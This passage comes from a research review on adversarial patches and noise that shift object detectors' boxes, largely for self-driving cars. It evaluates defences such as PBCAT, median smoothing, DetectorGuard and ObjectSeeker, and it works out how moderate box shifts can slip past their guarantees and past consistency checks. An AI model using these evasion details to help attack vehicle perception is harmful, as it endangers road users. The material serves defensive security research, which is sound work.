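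These attacks depend heavily on the exact model and image. Targeted noise made for one model succeeded on the other in only 3.37% of cases in one direction and 8.71% in the other. JPEG compression or slight blurring reduced targeted success to below 5% on both models.

Ran and Zhao used faint noise rather than patches. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) comes closer to a patch, since it inserts visible interface elements that draw the click away from the correct element, but it doesn't optimise their pixels. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) optimises physical patches to steer robots controlled by vision-language models, but the attacker chooses the robot's action rather than an object's position.

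### Is candidate selection the main obstacle?

Ran and Zhao's comparison is the best evidence that discrete choices matter, because it changed the loss but kept the model, noise limit and number of steps the same. Replacing the distance loss with one that matched the digit choice more than doubled targeted success on both models. Choosing a digit differs from choosing a candidate box, because with digits the attacker doesn't have to move a cluster of near-duplicate boxes, and no other accurate box can replace one that loses. The result still supports the broader point that a distance loss can mislead the attacker when a discrete step follows it.

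The digital results on PULP-Frontnet also fit the view that selection is a major obstacle. But besides lacking candidate selection, this network has no confidence score or class label, and it returns a position for every image, even one without a person. The attacker therefore doesn't have to preserve a detection while moving it, so we can't tell how much of the attack's success comes from the missing selection step and how much from having only one objective.

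The models and scenes are also much simpler. The car's localisation network has about a million parameters and covers a single district, and PULP-Frontnet follows one person in small images. The studies define success differently, as a small distance in metres, a missed turn, a click inside a chosen element or, for most attacks on detectors, an IoU below 0.5. A fairer test would be to train one network with both a direct position output and an ordinary detection output, then attack each output with patches of the same size.

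ControlLoc's switching rule displaced cars' boxes despite NMS, which is evidence that candidate selection is not decisive. Selection seems to be a serious obstacle mainly for attackers who use a simple distance loss. The need to keep the object detected is at least as plausible an explanation as selection for the remaining difficulty.

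## Defences when the object is still detected

A location attack has to leave the object detected under its correct label. This makes the attack harder to carry out, but may also help it get past defences, because most defences against patches are designed to stop objects from going undetected. Such a defence can succeed at this while the detector still draws a car's box half a width away from the car.

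### Training on patched images

Adversarial training, which Zhang and Wang used against faint noise, also works with patches. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on images in which each object had a 50% chance of carrying an adversarial patch. The patch starts as a square whose sides are about 28% of the diagonal of the object's box, or 42 pixels for a box of 100 × 110 pixels. PBCAT divides the square into 64 parts and keeps the 32 to which the detector's loss is most sensitive. It changes the pixels in those parts by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255 and adds noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image.

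The detector is trained on images that contain the patch, so if the patch always sat at the same point relative to the box, the detector could learn to find the patch and draw a box around it. An attacker might then be able to move the box by moving a patch. Li and colleagues therefore choose the patch's centre at random, from a normal distribution around the centre of the box. This makes the patch a less reliable guide to the box, but the patch is still centred on the object on average and its size still depends on the size of the box. They don't compare random with fixed placement, so it's unclear how much the randomness helps.

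The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, in per cent. "Noise training" is an earlier method that uses only faint noise over the whole image. AdvPatch is a patch that hides people from the detector, and AdvTexture is a clothing pattern that does the same. In the general test, every object in a COCO image carries its own patch.

| Detector and attack | Ordinary training | Noise training | PBCAT |
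|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, general test | 18.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, AdvPatch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| FCOS, general test | 17.6 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| FCOS, AdvPatch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR, general test | 7.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| DN-DETR, AdvPatch | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |

PBCAT gave much better protection than noise training against the two attacks that hide people. In the general test, it was 7.1 points better on Faster R-CNN but only about 1 point better on the other two detectors. On ordinary photographs of people, it lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 96.2% to 95.4%.

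None of these tests measures displacement, and average precision doesn't separate it from other errors. PBCAT trains on the detector's whole loss, so it may teach the detector some resistance to displacement. But its training patches are made to raise that loss by any means, not specifically by moving boxes, and Li and colleagues didn't test the detectors against a patch designed to move a box.

### A guarantee for the coordinates

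A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output by more than a stated amount. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives such a proof for the coordinates of a predicted box. Its method, median smoothing, runs the detector on 2,000 copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and takes the median of each coordinate.

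The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme values. If the left edge of the car's box is at pixel 158 in 95% of the copies and at pixel 600 in the rest, the mean is 180 but the median is still 158.

An attacker's change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the shifted cloud still overlaps the original one. The smaller the change is relative to the noise, the greater the overlap. The attack can therefore change the probability of any given output only by a limited amount, which keeps the median between two percentiles of the values measured without the attack:

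```
lower percentile = Φ(−ε / σ)
upper percentile = Φ(+ε / σ)
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The attack's size ε is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the percentiles are the 7.5th and the 92.5th.

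Suppose that, over the noisy copies of the unattacked image, these percentiles are 143 and 173 for the left edge of the car's box and 243 and 273 for the right edge. The medians are 158 and 258, which match the true box, and the top and bottom edges don't vary. No attack within the limit can then move either side of the box by more than 15 pixels. The four extreme cases are:

| Left edge | Right edge | Effect on the box | IoU with the true box |
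|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 243 | moves left | 0.74 |
| 143 | 273 | grows | 0.77 |
| 173 | 243 | shrinks | 0.70 |
| 173 | 273 | moves right | 0.74 |

The lowest IoU is 0.70, so the box passes Chiang and colleagues' test, which requires a worst-case IoU of at least 0.5. When all four edges vary, there are 16 cases to check. In practice, the method uses slightly wider percentiles to allow for sampling error.

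The number and order of a detector's boxes can change from one noisy copy to the next, so the method also has to match boxes across copies. It groups them by label and by position on a 3 × 3 grid, then sorts each group by position. It treats the label as a fifth coordinate and certifies a detection only if the label can't change and the box can't vanish.

A defence against location attacks needs this kind of guarantee, but this one covers only tiny changes. Spread evenly over a 416 × 416 colour image, an L2 norm of 0.36 changes each value by about an eighth of a brightness level. Even if an attacker puts the whole change into a 20 × 20 pixel square, each value can change by less than 3 levels out of 255. An ordinary patch changes pixels by far more, and Chiang and colleagues leave patches to future work.

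The guarantee also applies to few objects. On COCO, the certified average precision was 4.18% for YOLOv3 and below 2% for Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Smoothing also lowered YOLOv3's average precision without any attack, from 48.66% to 32.04%. The method runs the detector 2,000 times per image.

The smoothed detector may be more robust than its certificate guarantees, since an actual attack, DAG, reduced its recall by only 1.1%. But DAG was designed to disrupt classification, so this result is weak evidence about how far a location attack could move the boxes.

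### What patch certificates promise about overlap

Two related defences do give guarantees against patches. One of them, *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), runs a second network beside the ordinary detector to estimate whether each part of the image contains an object. Each of the second network's features depends on a window of only 33 × 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a limited number of them.

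DetectorGuard then compares the detector's predicted boxes with the places where the second network found an object. It treats any of these places that lie inside a box as explained. If the unexplained places form a large enough cluster, it raises an alert. Otherwise, it returns the detector's boxes unchanged.

For an object that passes its certification test, DetectorGuard guarantees that the detector will find at least part of the object or that the system will raise an alert. It does not guarantee a correct label or a minimum IoU. Xiang and Mittal chose this standard because a patch may leave only part of an object recognisable, and because a self-driving car that detects something ahead can still stop.

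A displaced box could trigger an alert if it leaves enough of the car uncovered. The defence uses a grid with cells about 8 pixels apart. At the default settings, a cluster forms only around a cell that has at least 24 unexplained cells, counting itself, within a distance of three cells. If the second network marks exactly the area of the car, the uncovered strip must be at least five cells wide, or roughly 40 pixels, to form a cluster. A 30-pixel shift would therefore pass without an alert, while a 50-pixel shift might trigger one. A box that grows in every direction would always pass, because it still covers the whole car. These figures come from the algorithm's rules, because Xiang and Mittal evaluated only hiding attacks.

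*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes the patch without looking for signs of it. It divides the image along 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, blacks out each side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on each of the 120 masked images. Some of these masks cover the whole patch, so the attacker can't influence what the detector finds in those images.

To avoid reporting the same object many times, ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked image if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily into one box that covers them all.

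The guarantee uses intersection over area (IoA):

```
IoA = area of the true box that the predicted box covers / area of the true box
```

For a certified object, ObjectSeeker always returns a box with the correct class and an IoA above a threshold T. In the main results T is 0, so any overlap is enough. The car's predicted box easily meets this standard after a 50-pixel sideways shift, with an IoA of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.33.

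Raising T helps only partly. IoA doesn't penalise a box for being too large, so a "car" box that covers an entire 416 × 416 image has an IoA of 1 with the car but an IoU of 0.06. The proof's formula also can't certify an IoA above 0.6 at the default settings, even if the masked image gives a perfect box. A box of the right size can be shifted by 40 pixels and still have an IoA of 0.6, with an IoU of 0.43. Xiang and colleagues discuss other definitions of robustness in appendices, but their main results use this one.

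ObjectSeeker may still expose some displaced boxes. Suppose a patch on the road moves the car's box, and one of the masks covers the patch but leaves the car visible, so the detector finds the correct box in that masked image. If the shift on the full image is 30 pixels, the displaced box covers 70% of the correct one, and ObjectSeeker discards the correct one. If the shift is 50 pixels, the displaced box covers only half, so ObjectSeeker keeps the correct one and can report both. That might let tracking software keep following the real car, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test it.

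| Defence | Attacks covered | Certified label | Certified box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Any change with an L2 norm below 0.36 | Unchanged | IoU with the true box of at least 0.5 |
| DetectorGuard | One patch | None | Any overlap with the object, or an alert |
| ObjectSeeker | One patch | Correct | Covers more than a share T of the object; T is 0 by default |

Xiang and colleagues compared two patch defences, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, on PASCAL VOC images, using the YOLOR detector and a square patch that covered 1% of the image. When the patch was well away from the object, ObjectSeeker certified 58.9% of objects and DetectorGuard certified 32.7%. When the patch could be anywhere on the object, they certified 18.0% and 12.0%. These percentages measure how often an attacker provably can't hide an object, and don't show protection against moving its box.

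### Comparing two models' boxes

Consistency checks look for disagreement between outputs that should agree. The method in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* runs an object detector and an instance segmentation model on the same image. The segmentation model outlines each object pixel by pixel and also gives it a label and a box. A detection counts as consistent if the two models give it the same label and their boxes overlap by more than a set IoU, for example 0.5. The score for the image simplifies to:

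```
C = 2 × matching pairs / (objects from detector + objects from segmentation)
```

If C is below a cutoff, the method labels the image as attacked.

The assumed attacker has full access to a model and adds noise of up to 16 brightness levels to the whole image over 40 gradient steps. The tests used 1,000 driving images and 30 pairs of models. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 50%. All 30 pairs scored above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%.

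Surprisingly, the best pairs were models with similar architectures. Noise made for one also disrupted the other but produced different false objects in each, so their outputs disagreed even more. An attacker who knows about the check can try to reduce this disagreement. The paper's strongest adaptive attack, which disrupts both models while making their candidate boxes more similar, lowered the AUC to 95%.

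These figures don't show how many false alarms a driver would get. The paper reports a detection rate of 99.9% for one pair but doesn't give the false-alarm rate at the same cutoff. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, a self-driving car that processes 30 images a second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

The paper has no separate test with displaced boxes. In its one physical test, the detector missed an altered stop sign at 20 and 25 metres, but the segmentation model still found it.

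The scoring rule suggests that moving one car's box far enough would lower C more than hiding the car, because the misplaced box also counts as an unmatched object. Suppose both models find the same ten cars in an image, each 100 pixels wide, and the attack affects only the detector. Moving one of the detector's boxes by 50 pixels leaves nine matching pairs, so C falls from 1 to 18/20, or 0.90. Hiding the car instead would give 18/19, or 0.95. Neither score would stand out, since clean images averaged 0.91 for one of the model pairs tested. If the box moves by 30 pixels, its IoU with the other model's box is still 0.54, and C doesn't change.

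Scoring each object separately would prevent nine unaffected cars from masking the tenth, but wouldn't help with the 30-pixel shift. The check would also fail if a patch moved the car's box by the same amount in both models. The adaptive attack is similar, but its loss doesn't specify where the boxes should go.

### Why a plausible shift is hard to flag

When a detector misses a car, a second model or an existing tracker may still detect an object there that has no matching box. If a patch moves the box moderately instead, the box still has the right label, a believable size and nearly the right position, so the check needs a threshold for how much disagreement is too much.

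The limit is hard to set because the models' boxes differ even without an attack. For a box 100 pixels wide, requiring an IoU of 0.75 instead of 0.5 would reduce the largest undetected sideways shift from 33 pixels to 14. But if one model places the box 8 pixels too far left and the other 8 pixels too far right, the IoU is 0.72, which would raise a false alarm.

Checking for sudden movement has a similar weakness. A 50-pixel jump between two frames looks suspicious, but an attacker who can control the box over ten frames could move it 5 pixels in each. The resulting movement may also pass a check for whether the object behaves like a car, which is how ControlLoc got past PercepGuard and PhySense.

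### What geometry and a second sensor could add

On a flat road, a camera image gives two estimates of a car's distance:

```
from the box's height = f × height of the car / height of the box
from the road         = f × height of the camera / pixels from horizon to bottom edge
```

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 and the car and the camera are both 1.5 metres high, a box 110 pixels high puts the car 13.6 metres away. The top of the box is then level with the horizon, so the second formula gives the same distance. Some changes to the box make the two estimates disagree, and others don't:

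| Change to the box | Distance from height (metres) | Distance from road (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Top edge 22 pixels lower | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Bottom edge 22 pixels higher | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Whole box 50 pixels to the side | 13.6 | 13.6 |

Only lowering the top edge makes the two distance estimates disagree, and a car that is really 1.2 metres high would produce the same box. Raising the bottom edge makes the car look farther away by both estimates. The check can't detect a sideways shift, because neither formula uses the horizontal position. A map of the lanes could help if the shift put the car somewhere implausible, such as inside a wall, but not if it put the car in the next lane.

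Depth estimated from the same image would provide another comparison, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* suggests combining depth with segmentation in future work. But the patch is in that image, so it could distort the depth estimate too.

LiDAR provides more independent evidence because a printed pattern changes a car's colours but hardly affects its shape. At 13.6 metres, the 50-pixel shift corresponds to 0.68 metres, which a LiDAR position accurate to 20 centimetres would reveal. This helps only if the software uses the LiDAR position. About half of the laser points from the back of the car would fall inside the displaced box, so a loose matching rule could pair the two measurements and keep the camera's sideways position. In the ControlLoc tests, LiDAR helped mainly when Apollo gave it priority over the camera.

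## Why location attacks have been studied less

The most common goal of the attacks listed in surveys is to hide objects from the detector. Many attacks use a loss that acts on the detector's predicted boxes, but few try to put a box in a particular place and then measure whether it ended up there. Whether location attacks have been neglected therefore depends on which attacks count as location attacks.

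### How surveys sort the attacks

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks on detectors into four types. Three are meant to cause a particular error: objects vanish, false objects appear, or objects get the wrong label while their boxes stay correct. The fourth type, "untargeted", succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. None of the four is specific to displaced boxes, and the paper's examples of untargeted errors are again vanished, false and mislabelled objects.

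Their own attack, TOG, could easily have covered it. The attacker writes down the detections that the detector should output, and each step changes the image x to bring the output closer to that list:

```
x ← x − step × sign( gradient of L(x; desired detections) )
```

L is the detector's training loss, and a further operation keeps the noise within its limit. To make the detector mislabel objects, Chow and colleagues changed the labels in the correct list. They could have specified a location attack by keeping the label "car" and moving the box's centre from pixel 208 to pixel 258, though the formula doesn't guarantee that the attack would work.

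*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian et al., 2022) groups patches by the task they attack, such as classification or detection. Its table of 13 detection patches lists the attacked model, the dataset and whether the patch was demonstrated physically (six were), but not the kind of error each patch causes. The table also omits LDAP, which had appeared nine months earlier and included an explicit location attack.

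Two later surveys do record the attacker's goal. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies 23 attacks on detectors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review paper, covers 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against self-driving cars' perception, including LiDAR and radar, and gives goals for 45 of them. An attack can have more than one goal, so the columns add up to more than 23 and 45.

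| Goal | Nguyen and colleagues, 23 attacks | Khan and colleagues, 45 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 11 | 32 |
| Fabrication | 3 | 16 |
| Wrong label | 6 | 7 |
| No particular error | 6 | no such category |
| Slower detection | 1 | no such category |
| Displacement | no such category | 6 |

The count of six displacement studies is generous. Khan and colleagues define the category, "move-in, move-out", as shifting an object tracker's box from its original position, but three of the six studies attack lane detection, one attacks depth estimation and one attacks trajectory prediction. Only AttrackZone, the projector attack, targets a tracker that follows an object. However, the survey's 48 studies also omit some of the clearest cases, the 2019 tracker-hijacking attack and ControlLoc.

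Displacement is missing from the other column partly because of how Nguyen and colleagues define their categories. They give shrunken boxes as an example of "object vanishing" and put attacks with no particular intended error under "random output". A location attack would have had to go under one of these headings. LDAP isn't in their table either.

Two papers from 2026 also omit location attacks. *ODPure* (2026), a September paper on removing backdoors from detectors, lists the effects of a backdoor as misclassification, disappearance and the generation of false objects, although ShrinkBox, a backdoor that resizes boxes, had appeared the year before. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), on patches for radar images, sorts the patches' effects into lower confidence, false alarms and missed detections.

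Other authors do mention displacement. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, list "mis-locating" as one of four attack objectives in the literature, citing one work for each, and warn that tiny changes in location can be catastrophic in applications that need precise boxes. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending self-driving cars, counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, misclassifies it or gives it a box with a low IoU.

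### A common loss term, an uncommon goal

Nguyen and colleagues say that seven of the 23 attacks they cover act on box regression, including DPATCH and the attack on region proposals, both from 2018. They list four of the seven under "random output". The other three aim to hide objects, fabricate them, mislabel them or slow detection. So attacks have fairly commonly included box location in their losses since 2018, but none of these seven has a displaced box as its stated outcome.

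The loss and the goal differ especially widely in *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its location term gives each selected box an exact destination by pulling both the top-left and bottom-right corners towards the point (0, 0). If it fully succeeded on the car from the earlier examples, the box would shrink to a dot in the corner of the image. But the attack's aim is to stop the detector from finding anything, so a second term lowers the score of the true class and raises the score for "background".

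Faint noise optimised with this loss and a term that disturbs fine detail cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO from 50.98% to 0.38%. The loss includes a target position, but it was used to hide objects, and its effect was measured as a general drop in detection performance.

Controlled displacement has therefore been studied less, but location terms have not. The surveys don't give an exact ratio, because the count depends on how they categorize attacks and which papers they include.

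None of the surveys offers an explanation for the shortage of location attacks. The surveys and other sources report facts that could explain it, but in nearly every case the connection between those facts and the shortage is an inference.

### Methods inherited from image classification

Zhou and colleagues state that most attacks on detectors stem from attacks designed for classification. Sharma and colleagues, for example, describe DPATCH as an extension of Brown and colleagues' patch for classifiers. Attacks that hide or mislabel objects are easy to adapt from classification to detection, since both can work by lowering one score and raising another. A classifier doesn't output a position, so attacks that move a box have no classification counterpart to adapt.

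The vocabulary still reflects this origin. Nguyen and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if the attacker specifies the class label, and they note that image classification uses the same distinction. An attack that moves a car's box exactly 50 pixels to the right without changing the label fits this definition badly, even though its target is precise.

The influence of earlier work on attacking classifiers may explain why location attacks were studied less in the first few years, but it doesn't explain well why they still are in 2026. Researchers were attacking box regression by 2018, and by 2020 TOG could take any list of detections as its target. Chow and colleagues argued that techniques for attacking classifiers don't apply to detectors. Like moving boxes, overloading NMS to slow a detector down has no obvious counterpart in classification, yet Nguyen and colleagues gave it a category.

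### What the measures reward

A badly displaced box lowers mAP at least as much as a missing one, so the metric does not favour hiding attacks. But mAP ignores the direction of a shift, so it does not measure how well an attack controls where the box moves.

Some attack success rates do discriminate against displacement. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, compared the number of boxes under an adversarial patch with the number under a plain white patch of the same size:

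```
ASR = average over images of  max(0, 1 − boxes with adversarial patch / boxes with white patch)
```

Suppose the detector finds four objects in an image with the white patch. An adversarial patch that hides one of them scores 25%. A patch that moves all four boxes by 50 pixels scores zero, because there are still four boxes. Chow and colleagues' success rate for vanishing attacks can be higher for the second patch. It counts the originally detected objects that no detection covers after the attack, so an object whose box has moved far enough counts as vanished.

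It is only an inference that measures like these discouraged location attacks. Researchers may instead have chosen measures to fit the attacks they already wanted to study. Pavlitskaya and colleagues counted boxes because they wanted to remove all of them. Zhu and colleagues wanted to move boxes in 2021, and Shahzad and colleagues wanted to shrink them in 2025, so each group wrote a success criterion to match. The lack of a standard measure makes papers hard to compare, but it's a small obstacle for researchers who already want to study location attacks.

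### Is displacement too difficult?

Ma and colleagues come closest to stating this explanation outright when they say that attacks before ControlLoc lacked precise control of location. Other authors leave the coordinates alone because they find that attacking scores works better. In preliminary experiments on YOLOv3, Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that the confidence term affected attack success more than the classification or localisation term did, so they built their loss on it.

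*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) makes a related argument about objectness, the score for whether a box contains any object. It argues that noise computed from the class loss or the box loss alone is unlikely to damage both outputs, while noise computed from objectness is more likely to damage all the detector's outputs. Dong and colleagues add that the class scores help determine which box the detector selects, so an attacker who only wants to cause errors doesn't need to target the coordinates.

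These arguments concern damage in general, though. Pavlitskaya and colleagues were trying to make the detector miss every object, so a loss on the confidence score was likely to work best. A test that measured how far and in which direction the boxes moved could rank the same losses quite differently.

The results of attempts to move boxes also weaken this explanation. LDAP needed a larger patch to move a box than to hide the object, which is a real drawback but hardly a prohibitive one, and ControlLoc nearly always succeeded in digital tests. Difficulty probably discouraged some people before 2024, but a working method has been public since 2024.

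### A missing person is easier to show

Li and colleagues, who developed PBCAT, call physically realisable attacks the more urgent kind and say that researchers have studied them widely because so many security-critical applications use detectors. Their main example is person detection, where the danger is obvious. Sharma and colleagues say that an early patch against person detection was meant to get an intruder past a surveillance camera. Khan and colleagues define hiding as making a traffic sign disappear, although their survey covers much more than signs.

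A single photograph is enough to demonstrate an attack that hides an object from the detector. If the photograph instead shows a box half a car's width out of place, the error looks like ordinary imprecision, and it doesn't seem dangerous until someone explains how it affects lane estimates or trackers. This probably influences which attacks people choose to build, but no author says so.

Location attacks may remain less studied because it is convenient to reuse existing attacks. *DisPatch* (2025) compares its defence with five others against hiding attacks on the INRIA photographs, using established patches such as AdvPatch. Nguyen and colleagues say that missing source code and incompatible software have hindered comparisons of attacks. They mark 12 of the 23 attacks they cover as having public code, and restricted their experiments to open-source methods. Later comparisons are likely to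 leave out attacks that are hard to rerun, whatever their goal.

The best evidence against the idea that location attacks are studied less because they are harder to understand is a scenario from Zhu and colleagues in 2021, in which a car mistakes a bus directly ahead for one in the next lane. That danger is as easy to understand as a missing pedestrian, but the scenario didn't lead to many more location attacks. However, they tested their attack, LDAP, only on stored images, so they didn't show it causing a crash.

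### Leaving out the rest of the car

Another review titled *SoK* (2022) examined 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars. It stresses that an error in one component doesn't necessarily affect the whole system, and it calls the lack of system-level evaluation the field's most critical methodological gap. Khan and colleagues found a similar focus on components four years later. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, only 15 include real-world tests. Almost all look for immediate effects, such as a missed object, and none examine gradual degradation. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still reports a critical gap in knowledge of how different attacks change the behaviour of real vehicles.

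Experiments that stop at the detector's output could miss more of the harm from location attacks than from other attacks. A displaced box does its worst damage later, in the tracker and the planner, which these experiments don't test.

Khan and colleagues attribute gaps like these to expensive hardware and closed test tracks, driving simulators with little support for physical attacks, and the small number of groups with all the necessary expertise. They offer these reasons mainly for the shortage of attacks on several sensors at once. It is a plausible inference that the reasons also apply to location attacks, since the ControlLoc trials needed two vehicles, a large monitor and a driving simulator.

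But leaving out the tracker should have raised doubts about hiding attacks too. Jia and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a tracker keeps following a car that goes undetected for a few frames, yet researchers went on publishing hiding attacks tested on single images. Leaving out the tracker favours hiding attacks only because a missing object looks dangerous without further evidence. So the last two explanations depend on each other, and seem stronger together.

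### How to tell the explanations apart

If the missing modules are the main cause, location attacks should make up a larger share of the studies that include a tracker or a planner. The known cases mostly fit this prediction. The 2019 hijacking attack, AttrackZone, ControlLoc, FlyTrap and the 2026 car camouflage all involve one or both, and ShrinkBox feeds its boxes into a distance estimate. LDAP is the main exception.

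However, these examples are hand-picked, and a rising number of them would prove little. The 2022 *SoK* describes nearly exponential growth in research on self-driving security, so the number of location attacks would rise even if their share stayed the same. A proper test would classify every detector attack by year, intended error and whether the experiment went beyond the detector, then compare the shares across years.

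Whole-system research could also grow without producing any location attacks. *Beyond Crash* (2026) argues for judging attacks by how the car drives, not only by accuracy on single frames. Its attack, JackZebra, uses a hostile vehicle to influence the victim car over many cycles of perception, planning and control and divert it from its route. The attacker doesn't need to move any predicted box to a chosen place.

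A small experiment could test directly whether location attacks have been studied less because they are harder. It would run TOG on the same images, with the same noise limit and number of steps, using three lists of desired detections: an empty one, one with wrong labels and one with displaced boxes. If the displaced list succeeded nearly as often as the empty one, difficulty would be a weak explanation. Another test is whether more location attacks follow ControlLoc, as they should if the obstacle was the lack of a working method. Its peer-reviewed version came out only in October 2025, so it's too early to tell.

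The effect of evaluation measures on which attacks researchers study is harder to isolate. Attackers of drone-positioning networks and click-predicting models routinely choose a target position, and researchers in those areas routinely measure position error. This is consistent with researchers designing attacks around what they already measure. But these networks always return a position, so attackers could not have chosen to hide the object instead. A cleaner test would be to add signed displacement to a standard detector benchmark and see whether researchers began designing attacks to change it.
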